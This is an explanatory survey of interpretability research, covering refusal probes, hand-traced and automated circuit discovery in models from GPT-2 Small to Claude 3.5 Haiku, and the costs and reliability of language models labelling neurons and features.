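Probing is still in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model. But some newer probes look for behaviour, such as refusing a request, and need no treebank. Researchers collect two contrasting sets of prompts, for example harmful and harmless requests, and subtract the model's average activation on one set from its average on the other:

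w = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

The result, w, is a direction in the model's activations. To score a new prompt, they multiply its activations by w and add up the products. A high total means the prompt resembles the harmful set.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) used probes of this kind and argued that research on them lacks the discipline of the older probing literature. Memorisation is less of a concern with these probes because they have no weights to train and researchers apply them to new data. The study still compared its probes with two controls, shuffled labels and random directions.

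These labels take very little work, since anyone who writes a prompt for the harmful set has already labelled it. A language model could write the prompts too, although it is unclear how many probing studies now get their labels that way. Whoever writes the prompt, its label records what the prompt asks for, not what the model does with it, so a probe meant to detect refusal may instead detect harmful topics. To tell the two apart, someone has to check which requests the model refused.

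## Circuits traced by hand, from GPT-2 Small to Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers who trace circuits have to make the annotations themselves, because treebanks don't record what an attention head does. They also ask a harder question than researchers who use probes do: which components produce a piece of information, which ones use it, and how this leads to the model's answer.

### The indirect-object circuit

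The standard example is the circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, traced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They chose the task because it occurs in ordinary language and has a simple solution: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

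"Interpretability in the Wild" tested GPT-2 Small on sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated, wrong name, averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers used a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence and on a copy with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Luke gave a drink to", which has no correct answer. Then they reran the normal sentence, replacing what one head sends directly to the output with what it had sent on the copy. If the logit difference falls sharply, the head was helping to produce the correct name. A computer can repeat this for all 144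 heads.

Three heads stood out. A head divides its attention among the words so far, and in these three an average of 59% of the attention went to the correct name. The team guessed that the heads copy whichever name they attend to, and tested this by calculating what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most likely outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called the three heads name movers.

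They next asked why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. Patching the connections from earlier heads to the name movers revealed four heads that turn their attention away from John. Another round found the heads that tell these four which name is the repeat. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | What its heads do |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
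| Previous-token heads | Copy information about "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | Use that copy to detect the repeat by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy "Mary" if the name movers stop working |

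The patching was automatic, but at every step people had to read attention patterns, guess what a head was doing, and design an experiment that could disprove their guess.

### Checking for missing parts

The team found the last group while checking whether they had missed any name movers. To their surprise, disabling all three known ones at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads then copied the name. A circuit can therefore look complete while leaving out heads that the model can also use.

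The team first checked the circuit by disabling everything outside it, replacing the output of each outside head with its average over the sentences with three names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference. But a simpler version without the backup and negative name movers came even closer to the full model, so the team could not use this check to determine whether they had found every part.

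They therefore added a test of completeness. It removes the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and compares the results:

incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average logit difference. Suppose a model has two mechanisms, either of which can do the task, and researchers find only one. Their circuit performs as well as the model. But if they remove that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's F is 0 while the model's might still be 3.5, which shows that the circuit is missing a mechanism.

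A complete circuit should have a low score for every subset K of its heads, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the team tried only some of them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave low scores. A search that added one head at a time to make the score as high as possible found subsets scoring up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. The circuit failed this test, which was the hardest, and the team could not explain why those particular subsets mattered.

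The account did predict a new kind of mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the correct name too should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

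"Interpretability in the Wild" skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads "due to time constraints" and left GPT-2 Small's neurons largely unexamined. It defended this narrow focus by comparing it to biology, where detailed work on one organism can teach researchers about others. The paper also took a first look at GPT-2 Medium, where some of the heads that directly affect the answer attended to neither name, and left the rest for later. GPT-2 Medium was also free to download and only about three times as large, so expert time is a more likely reason for stopping there than access or computing power. This is an inference, since the paper gives no reason.

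The published circuit gave other researchers a reason to use GPT-2 Small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studied the same task in the same model, partly so that its findings could be compared with the existing circuit work. The circuit's fame also makes it a poor test for automated researchers, because an AI agent that reports the right circuit may only be repeating its training data. Haklay and colleagues found that GPT-5 could describe the circuit's main groups of heads from memory, although it credited the work to Anthropic.

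### A 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether existing techniques for this kind of analysis would work on Chinchilla, one of the company's language models. Chinchilla has about 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small.

Their task also required a large model. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to study how Chinchilla gets from knowing the right answer to naming its letter. Versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters were right 25% and 26% of the time, about what guessing would give, while the 70-billion-parameter version was right 68% of the time. The smaller versions failed even when the question only asked which option matched a given word.

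Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, but the team did not need to patch them one by one to find those that directly affect the answer. A transformer's output scores are a sum of contributions from its components. For a component with output f(p) on prompt p, the contribution is:

direct effect = U f(p) / r

U is the matrix that converts activations into a score for each token, and r is a scaling factor that the team held fixed. One run per question therefore gives the direct effects of all components. Across 128 questions, 32 heads and 13 layers of neurons accounted for 80% of the total positive effect on the correct letter. When the team replaced the outputs of these 45 components with their outputs on another question, Chinchilla mostly gave the other question's answer.

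The researchers then sorted the heads by their attention patterns. Some attended to the correct letter, some to all four letters about equally, and some mostly to one fixed letter. A fourth group seemed to amplify information that was already there. The boundaries between the groups were not sharp.

Working out what information the heads use was harder. The team suspected that the heads attending to the correct letter represent something like "the second item in a list", but this was at best part of the explanation. To make the idea easier to test, they reduced the numbers that determine each head's attention to three dimensions, which didn't hurt its performance. If the idea were right, changing the labels from A, B, C and D to random letters should have made little difference, but the simplified heads then recovered only a third to a half of the performance.

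Lieberum and colleagues called the manual identification and classification of components "very labor intensive" and recommended automating it. Yet they had to classify only 32 heads, compared with 26 in GPT-2 Small, although Chinchilla has 36 times as many heads. Both teams looked only at components that mattered for one task, so the labelling did not grow in proportion to the model's size. The comparison slightly understates the labelling Chinchilla would need, because the DeepMind team concentrated on the last stage of the circuit and left much of the rest undiscovered.

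To study the larger model, one researcher also had to extensively redesign the team's code, and colleagues who maintained DeepMind's language models had to accommodate the changes. Most outside researchers could not have attempted the study, because DeepMind had not released Chinchilla's weights. The study shows that a team with access and engineering support could analyze a large model by hand, though the resulting account was less complete.

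### Automating the search

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) called manual inspection a major obstacle to studying larger models. Arthur Conmy had also worked on the indirect-object circuit. The team divided circuit research into three steps: choosing a behaviour and a way to measure it, deciding which components to treat as units, and patching activations until everything unnecessary has been removed. Their algorithm, ACDC, automated the third step.

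ACDC starts with all the connections between the model's components and works backwards from the output. It replaces what passes along one connection with its value on a corrupted prompt, such as the sentence with three unrelated names. It deletes the connection permanently if:

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

G is the full model, H is the circuit so far, and H′ is the circuit without the connection being tested. D measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the model's, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. The algorithm deletes a connection if removing it raises D by less than τ. If D is 0.050 and τ is 0.010, it deletes a connection whose removal raises D to 0.052 but keeps one whose removal raises D to 0.090.

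The team tested ACDC on behaviours whose circuits people had already traced. In one, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which people had already found by hand. These connections included all five types of component in the hand-traced circuit. In the team's main example on the indirect-object task, all the attention heads ACDC kept belonged to the known circuit.

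ACDC was less reliable at finding every part of a circuit. It usually missed the negative name movers, because it kept connections that help the model and discarded those that hurt it. Its results also depended on the settings. On two tiny networks built to run a known algorithm, it did badly when it used corrupted prompts but found one circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. The circuits traced by hand were also an imperfect standard, because they probably omitted some connections and included unnecessary ones.

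ACDC outputs a diagram of unlabelled components, and people still have to work out what each one does. The search also uses computation in place of expert time. The number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so Chinchilla would have around 40 million, and each test would take about 600 times as much computation as in GPT-2 Small.

Faster approximations soon greatly reduced the computation needed for the search. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) described one that can estimate the effect of every component from three passes through the model. Because their models were small, they could use a slower but more accurate approximation to build circuits from sparse autoencoder features, which crowdworkers rated as easier to interpret than neurons. Their method automatically found thousands of circuits in Pythia-70M, which is even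 smaller than GPT-2 Small.

They set a high cutoff for including components in a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects, "to keep the number of nodes we need to annotate manageable". The 86 components that remained reproduced only 21% of the model's performance on the task. Annotation therefore limited how much of the circuit they explained, but they named training the autoencoders, which takes a lot of computing, as the main bottleneck to working with larger models.

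### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that builds a new circuit diagram for each prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which it calls a frontier model, although Haiku was the company's lightweight model at the time.

The method has six steps:

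1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. This network resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features learn to reproduce what the model's neurons compute, and each feature can contribute to all later layers. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Replace the neurons with these features. The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make its output match the original exactly. They also fix the attention patterns at their original values.
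3. Draw a graph of the active features and the connections between them. The strength of a connection is the first feature's activation multiplied by its weight on the second.
4. Prune the graph. With the default settings, this removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.
5. Label the remaining features from the texts that activate them, and group those with similar roles into "supernodes".
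6. Test the resulting explanation by suppressing or strengthening groups of features in the original model.

In step 3, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for Texas receives 2.0 from a feature for Dallas (an activation of 4 times a weight of 0.5), 0.6 from one for states and −0.4 from an error term. The total is 2.2, and the feature is active if this exceeds its threshold. Because the inputs add up in this way, researchers can read the graph to see where each activation came from.

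Lindsey and colleagues prompted Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that Haiku first activates features for Texas, then combines them with features for capitals to produce "Austin", alongside a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". In another case, Haiku had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began, and suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku end the line with "habit".

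People still labelled and grouped the features. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable, and no automatic grouping method they tried was good enough. Which features belong together depends on the prompt. When the model had to produce the acronym "DAG", for example, three features for the word "digital" formed one group because only the word's first letter mattered.

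Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced researcher could often see the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture in one to two hours, though validation could take longer. This was much faster than starting a research project for each circuit, partly because the method used more compute. Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train, but they merge long chains of similar features. In one comparison on the 18-layer model that Anthropic also studied, they cut the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3, so people had less to read.

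The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. If failures take as long as successes, an expert spends four to eight hours for each success, including the failed attempts. More time would not help with some of the failures, because the method holds the attention patterns constant and so cannot explain why a head attends to one word and not another. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of features active near the correct option, but not how the model had found that option. The older methods are better suited to this problem, which resembles the one the DeepMind team had studied in Chinchilla.

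### Grouping features for five cents

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) tried to automate the grouping with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The model first describes each feature, based on five texts that activate the feature and the words the feature makes more or less likely. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or removes groups that seem redundant or irrelevant. Annotating a heavily pruned graph of about 80 features cost 3 to 6 cents, and annotating a denser graph of about 585 features cost 61 cents.

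Researchers compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated, on prompts such as "3 + 5 =". In one test, a language model saw a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In the other, the model had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features.

| Grouping | Correct feature | Correct texts | Features per group |
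|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| By GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| By GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The first test probably favours GPT-5 mini, which formed its groups from the same written descriptions that the test uses. People can also group features by their position or connections, which those descriptions leave out. The second test relies less on the descriptions, and people and GPT-5 mini did about equally well on it.

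A more demanding check used 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half with US states and half with countries. GPT-5 mini formed a group for the unstated state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, which suggests that the model being studied was using them.

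Patel and colleagues then annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, which would be unrealistic to do by hand. Human annotation would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours at one to two hours per graph, and would cost $70,000 to $140,000 at the $70 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid their experts. GPT-5 mini would cost $30 to $60, at 3 to 6 cents per graph. The two figures don't cover quite the same work, because the human estimate includes understanding the graph as well as sorting its features, and these graphs were heavily pruned. But the costs differ by a factor of more than a thousand, which is too much for those differences in the work to explain.

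A stronger model, GPT-5.4, rated the 1,000 graphs for signs of interesting computation. The researchers reviewed the ten that passed this filter and presented two. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The passage had not mentioned water, but the model went on to name a river, so it may have been planning ahead. In the other, features for several Academy Award categories were active at once. Since people looked at only ten graphs, nobody knows how many interesting ones the filter rejected.

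Patel and colleagues' method worked poorly on arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues had found that Haiku adds two numbers along parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism. Most named something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign. On a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups still scored 87% on the test of picking the right feature. A high score evidently shows that the features in a group have something in common, but it is little help in judging whether the group explains the computation.

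The human researchers had plotted each feature's activation across all two-digit additions, which makes a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" easy to recognise. Five snippets of ordinary text would rarely reveal such a feature, so a better labeller might need different experiments as well as a better language model.

Two other methods from 2026 use evidence beyond written descriptions. ADAG, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, groups neurons by how they affect and are affected by other parts of the graph. Probe prompting, by Birardi and Paulo, has a language model write related prompts and groups features by how they respond to those prompts.

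### Why Gemma 2 2B?

Patel and colleagues did all this on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in its family and far smaller than Chinchilla, whose attention heads DeepMind had classified by hand three years earlier. The cost of labels cannot explain that choice, because the cost of labeling with GPT-5 mini depends on the number of features in the pruned graph. A larger model would have cost about the same to annotate if its graphs were of similar size.

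Nearly everything the project needed already existed for Gemma 2 2B. Google had published transcoders for it as part of Gemma Scope, its collection of networks for studying Gemma. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) had announced free software for making attribution graphs of popular open-weight models and a website, Neuronpedia, for exploring them. Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, then replicated and extended the method, according to a 2025 overview by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. Neuronpedia also hosted the texts that activate each feature and the 15 graphs that people had annotated. Patel and colleagues list the use of a single model as a limitation but do not attribute it to cost. Still, anyone moving to a model without these resources would have had to train transcoders and pay experts for a new set of reference graphs.

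One way to avoid training transcoders is to build the graphs from the model's own neurons. Patel and colleagues tried this on the 100 prompts about capitals, using ADAG's software, but had to collect the activating texts themselves. GPT-5 mini placed only 21.6% of the neurons in groups, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the neuron graph had no group for Vermont. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons do not represent a clear concept, which Cammarata would dispute. Inaccurate neuron descriptions may also have contributed, since they were based on the texts that activated each neuron most, the same kind of evidence that had misled the InceptionV1 team about cats and cars.

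## GPT-4 labelling GPT-2: what automated labels cost and how good they are

Nick Cammarata had sorted photographs by hand for the curve study. A few years later, still at OpenAI, he had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* to label all 307,200 neurons in the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Although this model was small, the team was aiming at large ones. OpenAI explained in its announcement that inspecting neurons by hand is laborious and hard to extend to models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

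### How one model labels and scores another

GPT-4 both wrote the labels and tested them. For each neuron, the method has four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens from its training data and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with each token's activation beside it, and ask what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 only the resulting label and some other excerpts, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. This is called simulation.
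4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The prediction takes GPT-4's uncertainty into account. If GPT-4 gives a probability of 60% to "9" and 40% to "8", the prediction is 8.6. The score is:

score = Σ(sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √[Σ(sₜ − s̄)² × Σ(aₜ − ā)²]

Here aₜ is the actual activation on token t, sₜ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly with the actual ones, and 0 means they are unrelated.

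Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, give the example of neuron 546 in the first layer, which one label describes as "words related to retail and stores". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test text is "The shop sells cheap shoes":

| | The | shop | sells | cheap | shoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
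| Simulated from the label | 0 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The score is 0.84. The label correctly predicts the peak at "shop" but wrongly suggests that the neuron also responds to things a shop might sell.

The usual test used ten excerpts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five random ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that random excerpts alone make a poor test because most neurons are rarely active, which leaves little to predict.

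### Low scores, and lower ones for larger models

Most of the labels were bad: their average score was 0.151, and only about 1,700 neurons (0.6%) had a label that scored at least 0.8. The 1,000 best-explained neurons were mostly in the first few layers, and OpenAI called most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting".

Bills and colleagues also paid contractors to write and evaluate labels. People wrote better labels than GPT-4, according to OpenAI, and generally preferred labels with higher scores. GPT-4 was also worse than people at simulating neurons. A low score could therefore come from a bad label, a poor simulation or a neuron that has no short description.

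One experiment suggests that labelling single neurons was part of the problem. The team started with random combinations of neurons in one layer and repeatedly adjusted each combination to fit what its label predicted. The final combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's single neurons. The procedure optimised the score directly, so the gain may overstate how much clearer the combinations were.

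The explanations' scores fell steeply as the subject models grew. OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain. Cheap automated labels thus worked worst on large models, which people had been unable to label by hand, so a lower price alone would not have made those models attractive to study.

OpenAI had the weights of much larger models, including GPT-4, so lack of access was not why it used GPT-2. Its announcement does not explain the choice. The falling scores are one plausible reason, and the amount of computation is another, since OpenAI described the procedure as "quite compute intensive". GPT-2 was also already public, so the team could release every label without revealing anything about a commercial model.

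### Why scoring cost more than writing

Lee and colleagues repeated the method on a small budget and listed their costs. For every 1,000 neurons, GPT-3.5 wrote labels in five prompt formats for $2.50, but simulating and scoring those labels cost $80. Writing the labels with GPT-4 cost $200. The team could not simulate with GPT-4 because OpenAI's service did not return the probabilities that the method needs.

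The researchers tested only some of GPT-2 XL's neurons, in one case 20 random ones per layer, citing their limited computing budget. They also found a cheaper way to write labels, which was to show the labelling model ordinary text followed by a list of the most active words, without a number after every token. With GPT-3.5, this cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959 and raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.21. With GPT-4, the format made little difference to the score.

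Simulation is expensive because the model has to predict a number for every token, and it needs long worked examples to do this well. In its July 2024 post, EleutherAI compared the costs of writing a label and of testing it on five snippets:

| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price per million features, GPT-4o mini | Price per million features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a label | 963 | 30 | $160 | $3,400 |
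| Detection or fuzzing | 778 | 12 | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation | 24,075 | 1,598 | $4,700 | $96,000 |

EleutherAI replaced simulation with two tests, detection and fuzzing. In detection, a model reads the label and five snippets and identifies which snippets activate the feature. In fuzzing, all the snippets activate the feature, but some have the wrong words marked, and the model identifies which are marked correctly. If the label is "idioms", marking "over the moon" is correct and marking "he was" is wrong. Both tests need only yes-or-no answers, which smaller models can give reliably.

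EleutherAI measured the results by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct snippets accepted + share of wrong snippets rejected)

For detection, it used 50 snippets that activated the feature, spread evenly from weak to strong activations, and 20 random ones that did not. A model that accepts 40 of the 50 and rejects 18 of the 20 has a balanced accuracy of 85%, while a model that accepts every snippet gets 50%.

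EleutherAI then estimated the cost of labelling and scoring 1.5 million features from autoencoders for GPT-2:

| Method | Total | Per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods | about $200,000 | 13 cents |
| EleutherAI's method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | 0.6 cents |
| EleutherAI's method with Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | 0.09 cents |

The new tests account for most of the saving. At the prices above, simulating 1.5 million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about $144,000. The estimates cover only the calls to the labelling model, not the cost of training the autoencoders or running GPT-2 to collect the snippets.

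Even a cheap test of a label can cost much more than writing the label. Paulo and colleagues put the price of writing a label with Llama 3.1 70B at 0.02 cents. Fuzzing the label on 100 snippets cost about 0.7 cents, more than 30 times as much. Simulating the activations on the same 100 snippets with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost $2.19, because the model would have had to predict them one token at a time, since its provider did not return token probabilities.

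To see whether the cheaper tests were worse, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted 700 snippets. Fuzzing scores matched the human ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. An even cheaper test, which compares numerical representations of the label and the snippet, reached only 0.32. With 81 labels, the small differences between the first three may be chance, but there is no sign that simulation, the expensive test, matches human judgement better than fuzzing or detection.

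### A labeller trained for the job

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reduced the cost of simulation by training a small model to do it. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. They gave each neuron two labels, one for positive activations and one for negative ones.

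For each label, a version of GPT-4o mini that the team had trained on good examples wrote 25 candidates. The small simulator scored them, and the team kept the one with the highest score. Scores for the same neuron could differ greatly. For one neuron in the last layer, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a label listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

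Transluce spent $15,951 on writing the labels, now the more expensive step, and $5,174 on simulation. The total comes to 4.6 cents per neuron, or 2.3 cents per label. That is far more than EleutherAI's lowest estimate, mainly because Transluce paid for 25 attempts at every label.

For comparison, four experts wrote labels for a few neurons, and the one with the best scores, a member of the team, then labelled 100 neurons. This took six hours, or 3.6 minutes per neuron. The expert could check drafts against the simulator and wrote about three drafts per neuron. The automated labels scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55.

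Part of that gap could be an artefact, because the simulator had learned from machine-written labels. With a general-purpose model as the simulator, the automated labels still scored higher than the human ones, 0.38 to 0.34. The comparison also matched the best of 25 machine attempts against the best of about three human ones. This fairly compares what each method produces in practice, but it does not show that the model understands a neuron better than the expert does.

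At the expert's speed, one person would need about 55,000 hours to write all 917,504 labels. At the $70 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid their experts, that would cost $3.9 million, about 180 times what Transluce spent.

### What a high score can hide

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of OpenAI's highest-scoring labels, those with scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The neuron was active on 64% of them. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The team also collected text that activated the neuron, and only 50% of it fitted the label.

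Such labels can score well because the original test rarely includes the cases that would reveal their errors. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%. The label will therefore almost always get a near-perfect score, even though half of it is wrong.

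Huang and colleagues used a strict standard, counting any activation above zero as active, so some of the text that did not fit the labels may have activated the neurons only weakly. They also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between OpenAI's score and their own, but they looked only at labels that already scored above 0.8. A weak correlation within such a narrow range is little evidence of whether the score can separate good labels from bad ones.

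Many of the labels were also vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contained the phrase "related to". A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" could refer to pizza toppings, Italian food in general or both. Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations, although most people would find labels written as code harder to read.

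Later scoring methods address part of this problem. Both EleutherAI and Transluce include text that does not activate the neuron or feature, which penalises labels that fit almost anything. But random text is easy to reject. When EleutherAI replaced it with snippets that activate similar features, detection accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance. Similar features are often active on the same text, so the drop was not entirely due to poor labels.

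Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the top-activating examples were specific but often failed to describe weaker activations. Sampling examples from the whole range of activations produced labels that covered more cases, but some were too broad to be useful. A test that uses only strong activations would not detect a label's failure to describe weaker ones.

### Labels for what a neuron does

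A label can accurately describe the text that activates a neuron without describing the neuron's effect on the model's answer. To test for this effect, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from "The year after 2000 is". If the neurons carry the year, the model should then answer 2001.

The layers contained groups of neurons that affected the answer, but choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels generally worked no better than choosing them at random, except in tasks involving numbers. Choosing neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words worked much better.

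Bills and colleagues had themselves proposed a test of this kind, called ablation scoring. It replaces a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's predictions change:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations / change with the neuron's average activation)

If the simulated activations change the predictions by 0.02 and the average activation changes them by 0.05, the ablation score is 0.6. The team mostly used the correlation score because ablation took a lot of compute and the two scores seemed to agree reasonably well.

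A more direct solution is to write the label from the feature's effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn activations into word scores, then gives a labeller the highest- and lowest-scoring words. The second artificially raises the feature's activation on 32 short prompts and records which words become more or less likely.

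One feature was active mainly on text about business and competition, and it made words about war more likely. Together, but not separately, these facts suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

They tested the labels in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five had a higher average activation. On neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labels from top-activating examples passed 85.6% of the time, Transluce's passed 89.8%, and the two output-based kinds passed 71% to 74%. Choosing the best of 25 candidates therefore raised Transluce's pass rate by about four percentage points.

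In the output test, a judge saw three sets of text, each generated by the model while a different feature was artificially strengthened, and picked the set that matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. On one group of features from Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49% of the time with top-example labels and 55% to 57% with output-based labels. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

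Output-based labels also take less compute to produce, because researchers do not have to run the model over a large body of text to find activating examples. The first method takes a single matrix multiplication per feature. The saving should be greatest in large models, which need more compute to run, but the study tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

### What people still judge

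People now label small samples, mostly to check the automated methods. Typical examples are the 81 labels rated for Paulo and colleagues and the 100 neurons labelled for Transluce. Lee and colleagues used five members of their own team as raters because they considered the task "not suitable for crowdsourcing". Each rated labels for 48 neurons, one per layer, without knowing which prompt had produced each label.

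Researchers also use human ratings to compare neurons with features. For the circuits study described earlier, Marks and colleagues showed people the tokens and texts that activated each part most strongly, along with the words it made more or less likely. The raters wrote a description and scored how interpretable the part was from 0 to 100:

| How the team selected the parts | Neurons | Features |
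|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most important for verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Most important for guessing a profession | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Marks and colleagues recruited their raters, whom they call crowdworkers, from an online group for machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. The ratings were therefore closer to expert review, and the team acknowledges that the choice of raters affected the results. Even these raters often described a text's topic and overlooked its grammar, writing "text about politics" when the right label was "plural nouns".

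People also decide which features a model should use. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could tell them apart by gender. They inspected 67 features in its circuit and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, many because they tracked gender. Removing those 55 raised accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, such as male nurses, from 24% to 76%. They gave up on doing the same with neurons because almost none were interpretable enough to judge.

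EleutherAI later had Llama 3 70B label the features from this classifier. One feature was active on a mixture of punctuation and common words, and the model identified no pattern. When given the information that the feature made "her" and "she" more likely, the model revised its label. A good automated label could have saved Marks and colleagues some reading, but someone would still have had to decide that a profession classifier should ignore gender.

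### Did cheap labels lead to larger subject models?

The subject models did grow, but they remained much smaller than the models that labelled them:

| Study | Largest subject model | Parameters | Main labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | GPT-4 |
| Choi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | GPT-4o mini, with extra training |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | Llama 3.1 70B |
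| Gur-Arieh and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | GPT-4o mini |

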